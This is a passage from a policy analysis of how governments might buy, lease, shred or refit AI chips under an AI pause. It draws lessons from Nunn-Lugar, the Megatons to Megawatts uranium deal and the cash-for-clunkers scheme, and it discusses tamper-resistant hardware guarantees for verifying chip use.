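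Ulba now hosts a reserve of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns and manages, while Kazakhstan is responsible for the site's security, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. An international body could likewise buy a data centre's chips and leave them in place to run permitted work for the host country. Guarding the chips would cost more than shredding them, but the host would lose less.

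Payments between the United States and China are much harder to imagine. Nunn-Lugar money went one way because one side had money and the other had weapons it could not look after. In an AI agreement, both sides would surrender chips, and the richer side would surrender more. Suppose the two governments contributed equally to a fund that paid the same for every unit of capacity. If China had 11 percent of the world's capacity, as the AI Futures Project assumes, it would put in $50 of every $100 and its chip owners would get back $11. Most of the difference would go to American technology companies. No Chinese government would agree to this, and Congress would be just as unlikely to pay Chinese owners directly.

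Each government would more realistically compensate its own chip owners, which would also be natural if both countries agreed to destroy chips. They could still share the cost of buying chips in other countries. On the AI Futures Project's figures, those countries hold about 2 percent of world capacity, or roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026 on the lower estimate. Buying them at $17,000 each would cost about $12 billion, nearly twice what Congress authorised for Nunn-Lugar and its sister programmes in their first decade. Some of those chips belong to American companies, and some are in rich countries that would not sell cheaply. But two governments already spending hundreds of billions of dollars at home could afford it, and both would benefit if nobody else had a large cluster outside the agreement.

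## How Megatons to Megawatts financed uranium purchases through resale

While American aid was helping Russia scrap missiles, a separate deal nicknamed Megatons to Megawatts disposed of uranium from Russian warheads. Between 1995 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), and American reactors used the result as fuel. The buyer recovered its money by selling the uranium to power companies, so nearly all of the roughly $17 billion Russia earned came from the nuclear fuel market. A government that bought AI chips could try to recover its money by renting them out for permitted work. It would probably recover only part of the price, because chip prices include the value of the training that a pause would ban. The rented chips could also still train models.

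### The buyer, the seller and the price

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the deal in the New York Times in October 1991. Neff told Combs (2013), in *The End of the HEU Deal*, that he had calculated that the HEU in one warhead would be worth more than half a million dollars as reactor fuel. Days before the article appeared, he suggested the idea to Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's weapons programme, at a meeting in Washington. Mikhailov asked how much he could sell. Neff suggested 500 tonnes, which was roughly a guess, and Mikhailov said he could do that.

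In February 1993, the U.S. and Russian governments signed the *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons*. Russia agreed to convert at least 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year to low-enriched uranium (LEU) for five years, then at least 30 tonnes a year. The United States could use the LEU only for peaceful purposes. Either government could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

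The agreement left the price to two "executive agents": the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government owned until 1998, and Techsnabexport (Tenex), a company under Russia's atomic energy ministry. They signed their contract on 14 January 1994, the same day as the Trilateral Statement on Ukraine's warheads. According to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), a State Department adviser's account, the US government had held back USEC's signature until the question of Ukraine's warheads was settled.

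Reactor fuel has separate prices for its natural uranium and for enrichment, which the industry measures in separative work units (SWU). The agents agreed on $82.10 per SWU for the first year. At the initial prices, Russia could expect $8 billion for enrichment and $4 billion for natural uranium over 20 years.

Deliveries started slowly, as figures from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) show. The payments in the table cover enrichment only.

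| Year | HEU due (tonnes) | HEU diluted (tonnes) | LEU delivered (tonnes) | USEC's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | 186 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | 371 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | 359 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | 571 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | 719 | $381 million |
| 2000, to October | 30 for the full year | 27.9 | 804 | $443 million |

Russia then kept diluting roughly 30 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year and had diluted 425 tonnes by August 2011, according to NS Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts program eliminates 425 metric tons of uranium* (2011). In 2012 it shipped 864 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and earned $1.033 billion, according to Johnson's Russia List's *Russia could receive $17 billion from megatons-to-megawatts deal*. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

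The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* cites US energy secretary Ernest Moniz as saying that Russia received $17 billion in total. That is $34,000 per kilogram of HEU, somewhat less than the roughly $45,000 Kazakhstan got in Project Sapphire. At 25 kilograms per warhead, Russia received about $850,000 for each.

The US Energy Department said the fuel had generated nearly 10 percent of American electricity over 15 years, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Final milestone in U.S.-Russian partnership converting nuclear warheads into fuel* (2013). That was about half of the country's nuclear power.

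Taxpayers bore some of the programme's cost, although Centrus' *Megatons to Megawatts*, a page by the company that succeeded USEC, describes it as having had "no cost to taxpayers". The federal government, including USEC while it was still state-owned, paid about $480 million for natural uranium that Russia could not sell. The government had also spent $44 million on monitoring by 2000, and it planned to spend $630 million on measures that included keeping a closed enrichment plant in Ohio ready to restart. But it got the natural uranium in return for the $480 million, and Neff thought in 2013 that the larger part would by then have been worth more than a billion dollars.

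### How dilution works

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. Reactor fuel contains 4 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. To make fuel out of weapons uranium, Russian plants turned it into a gas and mixed it with a much larger amount of blendstock, uranium containing 1.5 percent uranium-235.

One kilogram of HEU at 90 percent contains 900 grams of uranium-235. Adding 29.5 kilograms of blendstock brings in another 443 grams, so the mixture weighs 30.5 kilograms and contains 1,343 grams:

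*(1 × 90% + 29.5 × 1.5%) ÷ 30.5 = 4.4%*

Timbie's figures for a full year are 30 tonnes of HEU and 885 tonnes of blendstock, which make 915 tonnes of fuel. At that rate, 500 tonnes of HEU would have made about 15,200 tonnes, the total that former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov expected in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*. The actual total was a little over 14,000 tonnes, probably because power companies ordered slightly more enriched fuel. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counted 13,723 tonnes of LEU from the first 475.2 tonnes of HEU, which implies an average enrichment of about 4.6 percent.

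Natural uranium would have been a cheaper blendstock, but the mixture would then have contained too much uranium-234, which is highly radioactive, and uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons. Russia instead took depleted uranium left over from the Cold War and enriched it to 1.5 percent. This enrichment used about 4 million SWU a year to deliver fuel containing 5.5 million. As Timbie admits, the process was an inefficient way to make fuel and made sense only as a way to get rid of bomb material. The enrichment also kept Russia's plants busy.

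The two gases are easy to mix but hard to separate, because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1 percent. Recovering the HEU requires enriching the fuel, typically in thousands of centrifuges, which a thief or a country without an enrichment plant could not do.

The United States could have reversed the dilution more easily than one might think. By the standard formula for enrichment work, recovering a kilogram of HEU from this fuel would take about 36 SWU, and reversing a year of dilution would take about 1.1 million. USEC promised in 2002 to produce at least 3.5 million SWU a year at its Kentucky plant, though the plant could not reach weapons grade without major changes. Dilution thus protected the uranium mainly against theft and resale. The United States had little reason to reverse the dilution because it already had plenty of bomb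 material, and reactors made the change permanent by consuming the fuel.

### Why Russia stopped deliveries

The deal nearly failed over payment for natural uranium. A power company usually bought natural uranium from a mine, had it delivered to USEC, and paid USEC to enrich it. When USEC supplied diluted Russian fuel instead, it still received the power company's natural uranium but didn't need it. Russia was owed payment for an equal amount of natural uranium because its fuel had replaced what USEC would have enriched. The natural uranium accounted for about a third of the fuel's value.

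Under the contract, USEC would pay for the natural uranium only when it used or sold it, or when the deal ended in 2013. American trade policy made a sale almost impossible. In 1991, US uranium producers and enrichment workers had complained that the Soviet Union was selling uranium at unfairly low prices. A 1992 settlement let Russia sell enrichment from dismantled warheads freely but banned new sales of Russian natural uranium whenever the American price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed below that. The American uranium mining industry employed fewer than 1,200 people, but it had a legal right to protection and nothing to gain from the deal.

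Russia therefore received two thirds of what its fuel was worth, while the natural uranium that made up the rest of the value accumulated in USEC's storage yards. In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the natural uranium that later deliveries displaced, along with a quota for selling it that would rise from 4 percent of the American market in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. Three Western companies tentatively agreed in June 1998 to buy most of this uranium. They backed out within a month, after documents for the upcoming sale of USEC to investors revealed that the government had given the company a large stock of natural uranium, which USEC planned to sell for cash. GAO puts the stock at nearly 73 million pounds, about as much as Russia's first five and a half years of deliveries had displaced.

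Russia halted shipments through much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that the programme was close to collapse. The two governments rescued it in March 1999. The Energy Department paid Russia $325 million for the natural uranium from 1997 and 1998, and promised to keep that uranium and a similar amount of its own off the market for ten years. The three companies received an option to buy future uranium, and Russia could take home whatever they declined. They declined most of it at first but bought much more once prices rose.

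Deliveries halted again in May 2000 because Russia feared that a creditor would seize payments to Russia passing through New York banks. The creditor, a Swiss trading company called Noga, had won an arbitration award against Russia and was asking American courts to enforce it. Deliveries resumed after President Clinton issued an emergency order shielding the payments.

A chip buyback could run into the same trouble if the government promised owners a share of future rental income instead of paying them on delivery. If rents fell or new rules prevented leasing, owners would stop handing over their remaining chips. Russia kept delivering for a while because it needed the money, but a large technology company could afford to stop.

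### A private company with a public job

The government sold USEC in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion, and the company remained the executive agent. It was supposed to pay Russia a fixed price, adjusted for inflation, until 2001, but the market price of enrichment fell below that price. In September 1999, USEC considered resigning as executive agent unless the government gave it $200 million over two years.

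GAO found that USEC was still making a profit on the Russian fuel because it was selling under old contracts at higher prices, though the profit was smaller than it had expected. The energy secretary wrote that the company's real need "may be much lower, or zero", and officials began interviewing possible replacements. USEC withdrew its request in December, saying that giving up the role would cost it more in the long run. As the only seller of so much Russian fuel, it could control how quickly that fuel reached the market. GAO criticised the government for having no plan to replace the company if it resigned.

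Neff thought no profit-seeking company could do everything the government wanted from USEC without a subsidy. USEC had to maintain American enrichment, develop better technology, keep jobs in Ohio and Kentucky, buy from Russia, and pay shareholders. A cloud company that managed leased chips for the government would have a similar conflict. It would know how to run the chips, but it would also earn more if they were used more, inspections were looser, and more kinds of work were permitted. The government would need a second operator ready to take over, and should probably not let the main operator decide which customers qualify.

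### Linking the price to the market

The agents also needed a price that would last until 2013. The fixed price had risen to about $90 per SWU by 2001, while the market price had been about 10 percent lower in late 2000. Shipments paused when the fixed price expired. A deal in February 2002 allowed them to resume in March, according to the Arms Control Association.

USEC and Tenex agreed to keep the price at $90 for 2002. From 2003, they would average published market prices over three years to smooth out sudden changes, then apply a discount. If necessary, they would adjust the formula so that Russia received at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013. The Bush administration withheld approval until USEC agreed to build a modern enrichment plant in the United States, then approved the terms the next day.

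Russia's income fell slightly at first and then rose with the market. Timbie valued a year's deliveries at about $700 million, including the natural uranium, while Russia earned more than $1 billion in 2012 from a similar amount of HEU. At a Russian parliamentary hearing in 1999, critics wanted the country to withdraw from the deal, and some analysts claimed that the HEU was worth ten times as much. Rybachenkov, who represented the foreign ministry there, defended the price as the market value of the fuel. In their article, he and Pavlov add that a buyer such as Saddam Hussein might have paid more, but that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such a sale.

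### Checking where the uranium came from and went

The United States had to make sure that Russia was not selling it new reactor fuel, which would have removed no bomb material. American experts could visit the four Russian sites that processed the HEU, measure its enrichment with portable instruments and examine the accounts. Later, they installed instruments on the outside of three pipes at the point where the gases mixed. These continuously measured the flow and enrichment of the HEU and blendstock going in and the LEU coming out, without interrupting the work.

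Russia had similar rights to visit USEC's plant and the five American companies that made the fuel. It wanted evidence that the United States was using the uranium peacefully.

Verification was weakest at the first step, when Russia dismantled warheads. GAO reported in 2000 that American officials had no access to the dismantling sites, so they could confirm that Russia was diluting HEU but not that the HEU had come from weapons. This mattered little, since any HEU could be made into a bomb. A chip's origin would be easier to establish, because chips have serial numbers and purchase records. Its use would be harder to check, because uranium leaving a pipe is either fuel or bomb material, while the same chip can run a permitted program and then a forbidden one.

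### Why chips would pay back less

Resale covered the cost of the uranium because the material could be safely used as fuel, and was worth about as much in that use as Russia was asking. Russia had no lawful customer who would pay more for HEU as bomb material, so the price of fuel determined the price of the deal.

Until a pause begins, customers can lawfully buy AI chips for training, which is their dangerous use. A price of $25,000 for an H100 therefore reflects demand for training as well as for running existing models. American courts might require the government to pay the chip's value from before the pause, but the government could then rent it out only for permitted work. Taxpayers would have to cover the difference between the purchase price and the rental income, however well the government managed the leasing.

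Russian uranium added new supply to the fuel market, which is why the miners objected. Most AI chips already serve the rental market, so leasing them back would not increase the total supply. But a training ban would push chips previously used to train models into competition for ordinary work. Cloud companies that still owned chips would then have reason to complain about a subsidised government competitor, as the uranium producers did.

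### What one chip would return

An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The middle of the advertised prices was $3.53, but customers often pay less than that.

A government that owned only the chip would not receive most of this. The earlier rental estimate left $1 an hour for the chip after the costs of electricity, staff, the server and the building. On the same basis, those costs come to $1.74 an hour at today's rent. Electricity is a small part of them. *Towards Green AI* (2024) gives the H100's power rating as 700 watts, so even if the building doubles the power needed, an hour of electricity costs about 7 cents at $50 a megawatt-hour.

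The table applies this to an H100 with three years of useful life left, rented for 7,000 hours a year. It uses the same discount rate and yearly fall in income as the earlier estimate.

| What the government does with an H100 | First year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases it at the October 2026 rent | $7,000 | $15,000 |
| Leases it after a training ban cuts rents by a quarter | $2,200 | $4,700 |
| Shreds it and resells its share of the server | $3,000 | $3,000 |
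| Sells the metal | Less than $50 | Less than $50 |

A modest fall in rents would sharply reduce what the chip earns, because the other costs would stay the same. If rents fell by more than about 37 percent, the chip would earn nothing after those costs. A government that had also bought the server and the building could keep operating the chip at lower rents, since it would only need to cover running costs, but it would have paid more at the start.

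Before a ban, a chip like this would be worth about $8,500 based on its replacement cost, or about $15,000 based on its rental income. Leasing it after a quarter's fall in rents would therefore recover between a third and just over half of the price. Leasing a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $220 million in the first year, compared with $700 million at today's rents.

Current rents could also be a poor guide to what the government would collect. In 2026 they have risen by 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January. A ban would remove the part of the increase that comes from training, but nobody has published how large that part is.

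Rent would take longer to repay a server's purchase price in China than in the United States. One seller was asking 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, while the highest monthly rent in the Shanghai region was 85,000 yuan, according to SMM's market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At that rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, before any costs, though SMM warns that a single quote cannot represent the market. At the American prices used here, rent would repay the price of a new server in less than two years.

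### What scrap would return

Shredded chips are worth very little. The metal in an AI accelerator is mostly copper, and most of the copper is in the heat sink, the block that carries heat away from the processor. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, estimates how much A100 material its training runs used up. Copper made up about 94 percent of the five main elements listed, followed by small amounts of iron, tin, silicon and nickel.

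No reliable scrap price for AI chips seems to be available, so the figure in the table is a guess. If a chip and its heat sink contain 2 kilograms of copper and copper sells for $10 a kilogram, the copper is worth $20. Doubling that to allow for gold and other metals on the circuit board gives $40. That would cover less than a tenth of the $500 assumed earlier for removing and shredding each chip.

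Selling parts would bring in more if the government had bought whole servers. Apart from the AI chips, the equipment in a new H100 server costs about $9,500 per chip, including ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network equipment. Other buyers could use much of this equipment, but it wouldn't enable them to train a large model. If it sold for a third of its original price, the government would get back about $3,000 per chip. After a ban that cut rents by a quarter, that would be nearly two thirds of what leasing would bring in, and the AI chip would be permanently out of use.

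### Whether a leased chip is safe enough

If a government spent billions of dollars on chips and then leased them out, the chips would be no less dangerous, because they could still do everything they could do before the purchase. Diluted uranium has to go through an enrichment plant before it can be used in a weapon, whereas a data centre may need only new software to begin forbidden training. At the largest sites, that training could pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within hours.

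The best reply is that the government could disconnect the servers from each other, which would make the chips slow to misuse. Large training runs depend on very fast links between chips. Inside a server, an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The same book estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes of memory to hold and about 560 gigabytes to train. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it could run such a model comfortably and even start training one, but on its own it would need about four years to reach the draft treaty's limit.

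If each server had only a slow connection for receiving questions and sending answers, inspectors could look for forbidden cables instead of trying to identify forbidden programs. To restore a large training cluster, someone would have to bring in switches and rewire whole halls, which might take weeks and would be hard to hide. Rewiring would still be much faster than building an enrichment plant. The slow connections would also reduce the government's rental income, because the largest commercial models probably need more than one server to run.

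Leased chips also wear out within a few years, so if production has stopped, they are used up much as reactor fuel is. Because the government would own the chips, it could shred them at the end of a lease, or earlier in a crisis, without paying for the hardware again. It would not have that option if it only monitored chips that companies still owned.

However, it might find the option hard to use. By 2000, Russian fuel made up more than half of USEC's annual sales. The company closed its Ohio plant the following year, and American officials had to worry about how to keep reactors running if Russia stopped deliveries. Similarly, if hospitals and banks came to depend on leased chips, and the treasury came to depend on the rent, any official who proposed shredding the chips would face strong opposition.

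A government could reduce the danger by leasing only the chips that are least useful for training. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a customer in Beijing offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on 12 October 2026, and gives 43,000 yuan for a server of H20s. The H20 therefore earns about half the H100's rent with less than a sixth of its computing capacity. A government that leased H20s and shredded H100s would earn more than three times as much rent per unit of training capacity left in use as it would by leasing H100s. The United States could do little of this with its present stock, because Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers.

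## What cash for clunkers shows about replacement after a buyback

If a government bought and shredded AI chips, their former owners would have cash, empty racks and customers to serve, so many of them would probably buy new chips. The best-studied case of such replacement is cash for clunkers, under which the US government paid nearly $3 billion in 2009 to get about 680,000 old cars and trucks off the road. Roughly half of the people it paid would have bought a new car in the same two months anyway, and most of the others bought only several months earlier than they otherwise would have. If a government bought 30 percent of the world's AI chips, factories could replace them in about six months at the 2026 rate of production. Replacement would be welcome if the new chips had built-in limits on their use, but nobody seems to sell such chips yet.

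### How the scheme worked

The main aims of cash for clunkers, officially the Car Allowance Rebate System, were to stimulate the economy and promote sales of vehicles with higher fuel economy, according to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. In June 2009, Americans were buying new cars at a rate 27 percent below the year before. Because the program was meant to promote sales, owners got nothing for simply scrapping an old car. The government paid a credit to the dealer when the owner bought a new car or leased one long-term.

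The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which ran the program, set out the rules in its report to Congress, *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009). The old vehicle had to be drivable, less than 25 years old and, in most cases, rated at 18 miles per gallon or less. The owner also had to have kept it insured and registered for the past year, so that people couldn't buy an old vehicle just to claim the money. The new vehicle could have a list price of up to $45,000. A new passenger car had to get at least 22 miles per gallon. Its buyer received $3,500 if the car got 4 to 9 miles per gallon more than the old vehicle, and $4,500 if it got at least 10 more. Trucks had lower thresholds.

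Congress provided $1 billion, and the agency prepared for at most 250,000 sales over four months. Dealers entered more than 100,000 sales in the first week. Congress added $2 billion on 7 August, but the scheme still had to close on 24 August. Reviewers rejected more than 90 percent of the first claims for incomplete paperwork, and the agency needed over 7,000 people to clear the backlog. It eventually paid 677,842 claims worth $2.85 billion.

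Officials who had run similar schemes in Germany, Texas and California made NHTSA very worried that people would put the old cars back on the road. Dealers therefore had to destroy each engine by draining the oil, replacing it with a 40 percent solution of sodium silicate, and running the engine briefly. They also had to mark the title "Junk Automobile". Scrapyards could sell most of the parts but not the engine, and had 180 days to crush or shred what was left. By December 2009 NHTSA had found no evidence of widespread fraud, although many yards had not yet reached that deadline.

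A government buying chips could copy this procedure and disable each chip before anyone moved it, but it would need to supervise its contractors much more closely. Scrapyards paid $50 to $125 for a clunker, while a working H100 sells for thousands of dollars, so a dishonest contractor would gain far more by diverting a chip than a clunker.

### How many sales the scheme caused

A buyback's additionality is the share of surrendered goods that would have stayed in use without the payment. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the owners would otherwise have done.

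NHTSA surveyed buyers, and 88 percent of those who answered said the scheme was their main reason for buying that month. Those who had planned to replace their vehicle eventually said they would have kept the old one for another 2.87 years on average. But dealers gave out the survey, apparently not to everyone, and only 27 percent of buyers returned it. Buyers who had just received $4,000 may also have overstated how much it influenced them.

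Monthly sales are not much better evidence, because they were already volatile and carmakers' own discounts can also make them jump. Americans bought 860,000 new cars and light trucks in June 2009, 1.26 million in August and 746,000 in September, which looks like a burst of early buying followed by a slump. To isolate the scheme's effect, economists looked for comparison groups that it had affected less or not at all.

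Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared car purchases across 957 American cities and towns. In July and August 2009, purchases jumped much more in places that had many eligible clunkers in 2008, relative to their normal car sales, than in places that had few. They estimated that the scheme caused about 360,000 purchases that would not have happened in those months, assuming that the places with the fewest clunkers were unaffected. The version published in 2012 puts the number at 370,000. Purchases were then lower in the places with many clunkers than in the others, and by the end of March 2010 the two groups' total purchases since July were almost equal.

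Cities with many clunkers were also more rural and had higher unemployment, which might have affected car sales. Mian and Sufi controlled for these differences. They also repeated the comparison from other starting months going back to 2004, and never found such a large rise or such a sharp drop afterwards. They admit their method would miss any effect that raised sales equally everywhere.

Li, Linn and Spiller (2013), in *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"*, compared changes in vehicle sales in the United States and Canada, and estimated that the scheme added about 370,000 US sales in July and August. That means about 45 percent of the money went to people who would have bought a new vehicle anyway. They could not rule out that the scheme produced little or no gain in sales beyond the end of 2009.

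*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2014) makes the cleanest comparison, using records for all households in Texas. The scheme accepted old vehicles rated at 18 miles per gallon but not 19. Households just on either side of that cutoff should be alike in most other ways, so any sudden difference in their purchases is probably due to the scheme. Nearly 60 percent of the subsidised buyers would have bought during the scheme's two months anyway. The others bought earlier than they otherwise would have, since by seven to nine months after the scheme ended, households on both sides of the cutoff were equally likely to have bought a new vehicle.

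The estimates differ somewhat, but all are far below what buyers reported in the survey. The government paid about $7,900 per additional sale if 360,000 sales were additional, and about $10,500 if only 40 percent were. These figures cover only the two months of the scheme. Over a year, there may have been no additional sales at all.

The two aims also conflicted. Hoekstra and colleagues found that the fuel-economy rules led buyers to choose smaller, cheaper cars and spend about $5,000 less than they otherwise would have. They estimate that this reduced carmakers' revenue by $3 billion to $4 billion in less than a year.

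### What the scrapped cars had left

These studies count new cars sold, but the effect of a chip buyback would depend on what happened to the old chips. Without the scheme, a family that was going to buy a new car in August anyway might have traded in its old truck, and someone else might have driven it for years. Because the scheme destroyed the trade-ins, the family's purchase could have taken a truck out of use without adding to car sales.

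How much scrapping a trade-in achieved depends on how long the vehicle would otherwise have lasted. The average trade-in was 14 years old and had 160,000 miles on it. *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively* (Linn, 2020) says that owners tend to drive old vehicles relatively little in their last years, and that many of the trade-ins would probably have been scrapped within a few years anyway. But owners who answered the NHTSA survey had driven their trade-ins about 9,400 miles in the past year, which suggests that many were still everyday cars.

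Linn explains why payments attract goods near the end of their lives, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Suppose a car needs $2,000 of repairs. If an identical car in working order costs $1,000, it makes sense for the owner to scrap the old one. If the replacement costs $3,000, the owner will probably pay for the repairs. A $500 scrappage payment lowers that $3,000 to $2,500, which will change the minds of some owners who were already close to scrapping their cars. Owners who expect to drive a lot value their cars more and will usually refuse the payment.

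Older programmes in California had the same problem. ACCESS Magazine's *Scrapping Old Cars* reports that participants in a Bay Area buyback drove their cars less than the Californian average. Sandler's *Clunkers or Junkers?* (2012) used emissions inspections to compare cars retired under a long-running local programme with similar cars that stayed in use. It found that adverse selection remained a problem throughout and that the programme became steadily less cost-effective as the cars depreciated.

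For cars, the usual test is what the government paid for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided.

| Estimate | Cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's forecast of 9 million tons over 25 years, divided into the $2.85 billion of credits | $317 |
| Li and colleagues, after allowing for other pollutants | $92 to $288 |
| Knittel's best case | $237 |
| Knittel's conservative assumptions | More than $365 |
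| Linn's model of a flat $500 for any vehicle over ten years old | $610 |
| Linn's model with payments tied to estimated future emissions | About $300 |

Knittel (2009) made his estimates while the scheme was still running. NHTSA itself valued the carbon savings at $278 million, about a tenth of what the credits cost. GAO found that the scheme's average credit of about $4,200 was larger than the incentives in other vehicle retirement programmes, which ranged from about $300 to $3,500.

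### Which chips owners would sell

The computing a chip would still have done is the equivalent of a car's remaining miles. If chips last six years, an A100 with one year left can supply 0.32 H100-equivalents for that year, while a new B300 can supply 2.53 for six years, or about 47 times as much computing in total. An owner offered the same price for either would sell the A100.

Owners could also hand over chips that fail in long training runs, spares they have never installed, and chips in storage waiting for a power connection. The program might then count many surrendered chips while the amount of AI computing in the world hardly changed. A price schedule that reflects age, capacity and condition would discourage this.

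But even a fair price would not stop replacement. Owners held about 6.7 million H100-equivalents of chips shipped before 2025, worth about $80 billion at the end of 2025 if chips last six years. If the government had bought them all for that sum, the owners could have bought 4.7 million H100-equivalents of new chips at the B300's price. That is 70 percent of the capacity they gave up, but the new chips would last longer, so over their lifetimes they could do as much computing as the old ones could have done in their remaining years.

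This follows because the estimate values chips by the share of their useful life remaining. An owner who receives market value can buy new chips that provide the same amount of future computing, in which case the government has paid for an upgrade. The new chips would also do more work for the same electricity, which matters to a data centre that can't get a bigger grid connection.

The value of a buyback also depends on how long the chips would have stayed in use without it. Companies retire working chips mainly because newer ones do more computing with the same power and space. If factories keep making new chips, a five-year-old chip may have only a year of use left, so buying it achieves little. If production stops, its owner has nothing better to replace it with and may keep it running for much longer. In Linn's repair example, owners likewise repair more when replacements cost more.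 A production limit would therefore make buying old chips more worthwhile.

### How fast factories would refill the stock

If sales were flat in 2026, as assumed earlier, the world's stock grew by about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a month and reached about 36 million in October. The table shows how long production would take to return capacity to its level on the day of a purchase. The last column instead uses Epoch AI's trend of capacity growing 3.3-fold a year. That column starts from a larger stock, almost 50 million, but the starting size does not affect the recovery time.

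| Share of stock bought | Capacity removed on the lower estimate | What owners had paid for it | Months to refill at flat sales | Months to refill on Epoch's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.6 million | $56 billion | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 percent | 10.8 million | $168 billion | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 50 percent | 18 million | $280 billion | 10.5 | 4.1 |

This would happen even if nobody ordered extra chips. The table counts only chips that factories would have produced anyway, so capacity would still be lower than if the government had bought nothing. If it bought 30 percent and sales stayed flat, capacity a year later would be 19 percent lower than without the purchase. On Epoch's trend, it would be only 9 percent lower, and the industry would catch up in about another month. A government could spend well over $100 billion to delay the growth of AI computing by a few weeks or months.

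Extra orders from the former owners would shrink even that gain, by an amount that depends on how much factories can raise production. In 2009 American dealers had large stocks of unsold cars, and carmakers raised production to meet the new demand. Chipmakers probably have less spare capacity, since rents have risen in 2026 even for old GPUs. If production could not rise at all, the former owners could replace their chips only by outbidding other customers. The buyback would then reduce the world's computing capacity by the full amount bought, and much of the money would reach Nvidia and its suppliers through higher prices.

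That is a better result than the clunkers scheme suggests, but it would probably not last. Higher prices would give manufacturers both the money and a reason to build more factories. By the time those opened, the chips the government had shredded would have been close to retirement anyway, while the new factories would keep producing for many years. A buyback without a production limit would therefore mainly subsidise replacing old chips with new ones, and could eventually leave the world with more AI chips than if the government had done nothing.

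A production limit would have to be strict to keep the stock from growing back after a buyback. If the government bought half of the October 2026 stock, 18 million H100-equivalents would remain. If chips last six years, about 3 million of those would wear out or become obsolete in an average year, so factories could make only 250,000 a month, about 85 percent less than they do now. If chips last three years, factories could make 500,000 a month, still about 70 percent less than now. The cut would have to be even deeper at first, because most of the chips are new and few would be retired.

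A complete halt in production would eventually shrink the stock without a buyback. If chips lasted only three years, hardly any of today's would still be running by late 2029, and the government could save its money by waiting. If they lasted six years, about 96 percent of today's capacity would remain at that point. Six years is probably closer to what would happen during a halt, when owners could not order better chips. In that case, a buyback could remove several years of use from most of the chips it covered, far more than cash for clunkers achieved.

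### Refitting or exchanging chips

A recall or trade-in programme is meant to replace chips. The government would let the owner keep a working chip, as long as it could no longer be used to break the rules unnoticed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the kind of hardware this would need, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second, smaller processor would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or, in stricter versions, block computations that broke agreed rules. The designers could change the rules later by updating the software.

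Even if all new AI chips had such a device, countries would still have many older chips without it. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. They hope authorities could then recall and refit "some fraction" of the chips, but don't estimate how many. Inspectors would visit the rest at random to check that the registered owners still had them and had not put them into a powerful unregistered cluster.

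The hardware for this is not ready. Companies already sell security modules and tamper-resistant cases that do parts of the job, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have published designs. But Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs would often be too weak for an agreement between rival states. Chipmakers rush to release new products, and their customers can't easily judge how secure those products are. The enclosure is especially hard because engineers can't prove mathematically that it will resist a physical attack, while they can sometimes prove that software is secure.

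The device would also have to satisfy governments that suspect each other of hiding back doors in it. They could design it together, with every choice open to challenge. Or the device could use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors, so each might build its own, one inside the other.

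Factories would need supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors pick one finished device in a thousand and examine it thoroughly. If a manufacturer has slipped in *n* compromised devices and inspectors sample a share *p* of the output, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

Sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one compromised device if there are a thousand of them, but only about 10 percent if there are a hundred. This check therefore works better against large-scale cheating than against a few bad chips. The plan also includes continuous monitoring of the factory and independent tests of every guarantee processor.

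No AI chip that meets this standard appears to be on sale as of October 2026, so a government that announced a trade-in today would have no replacement chip to offer. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that ideal versions were at least two years away.

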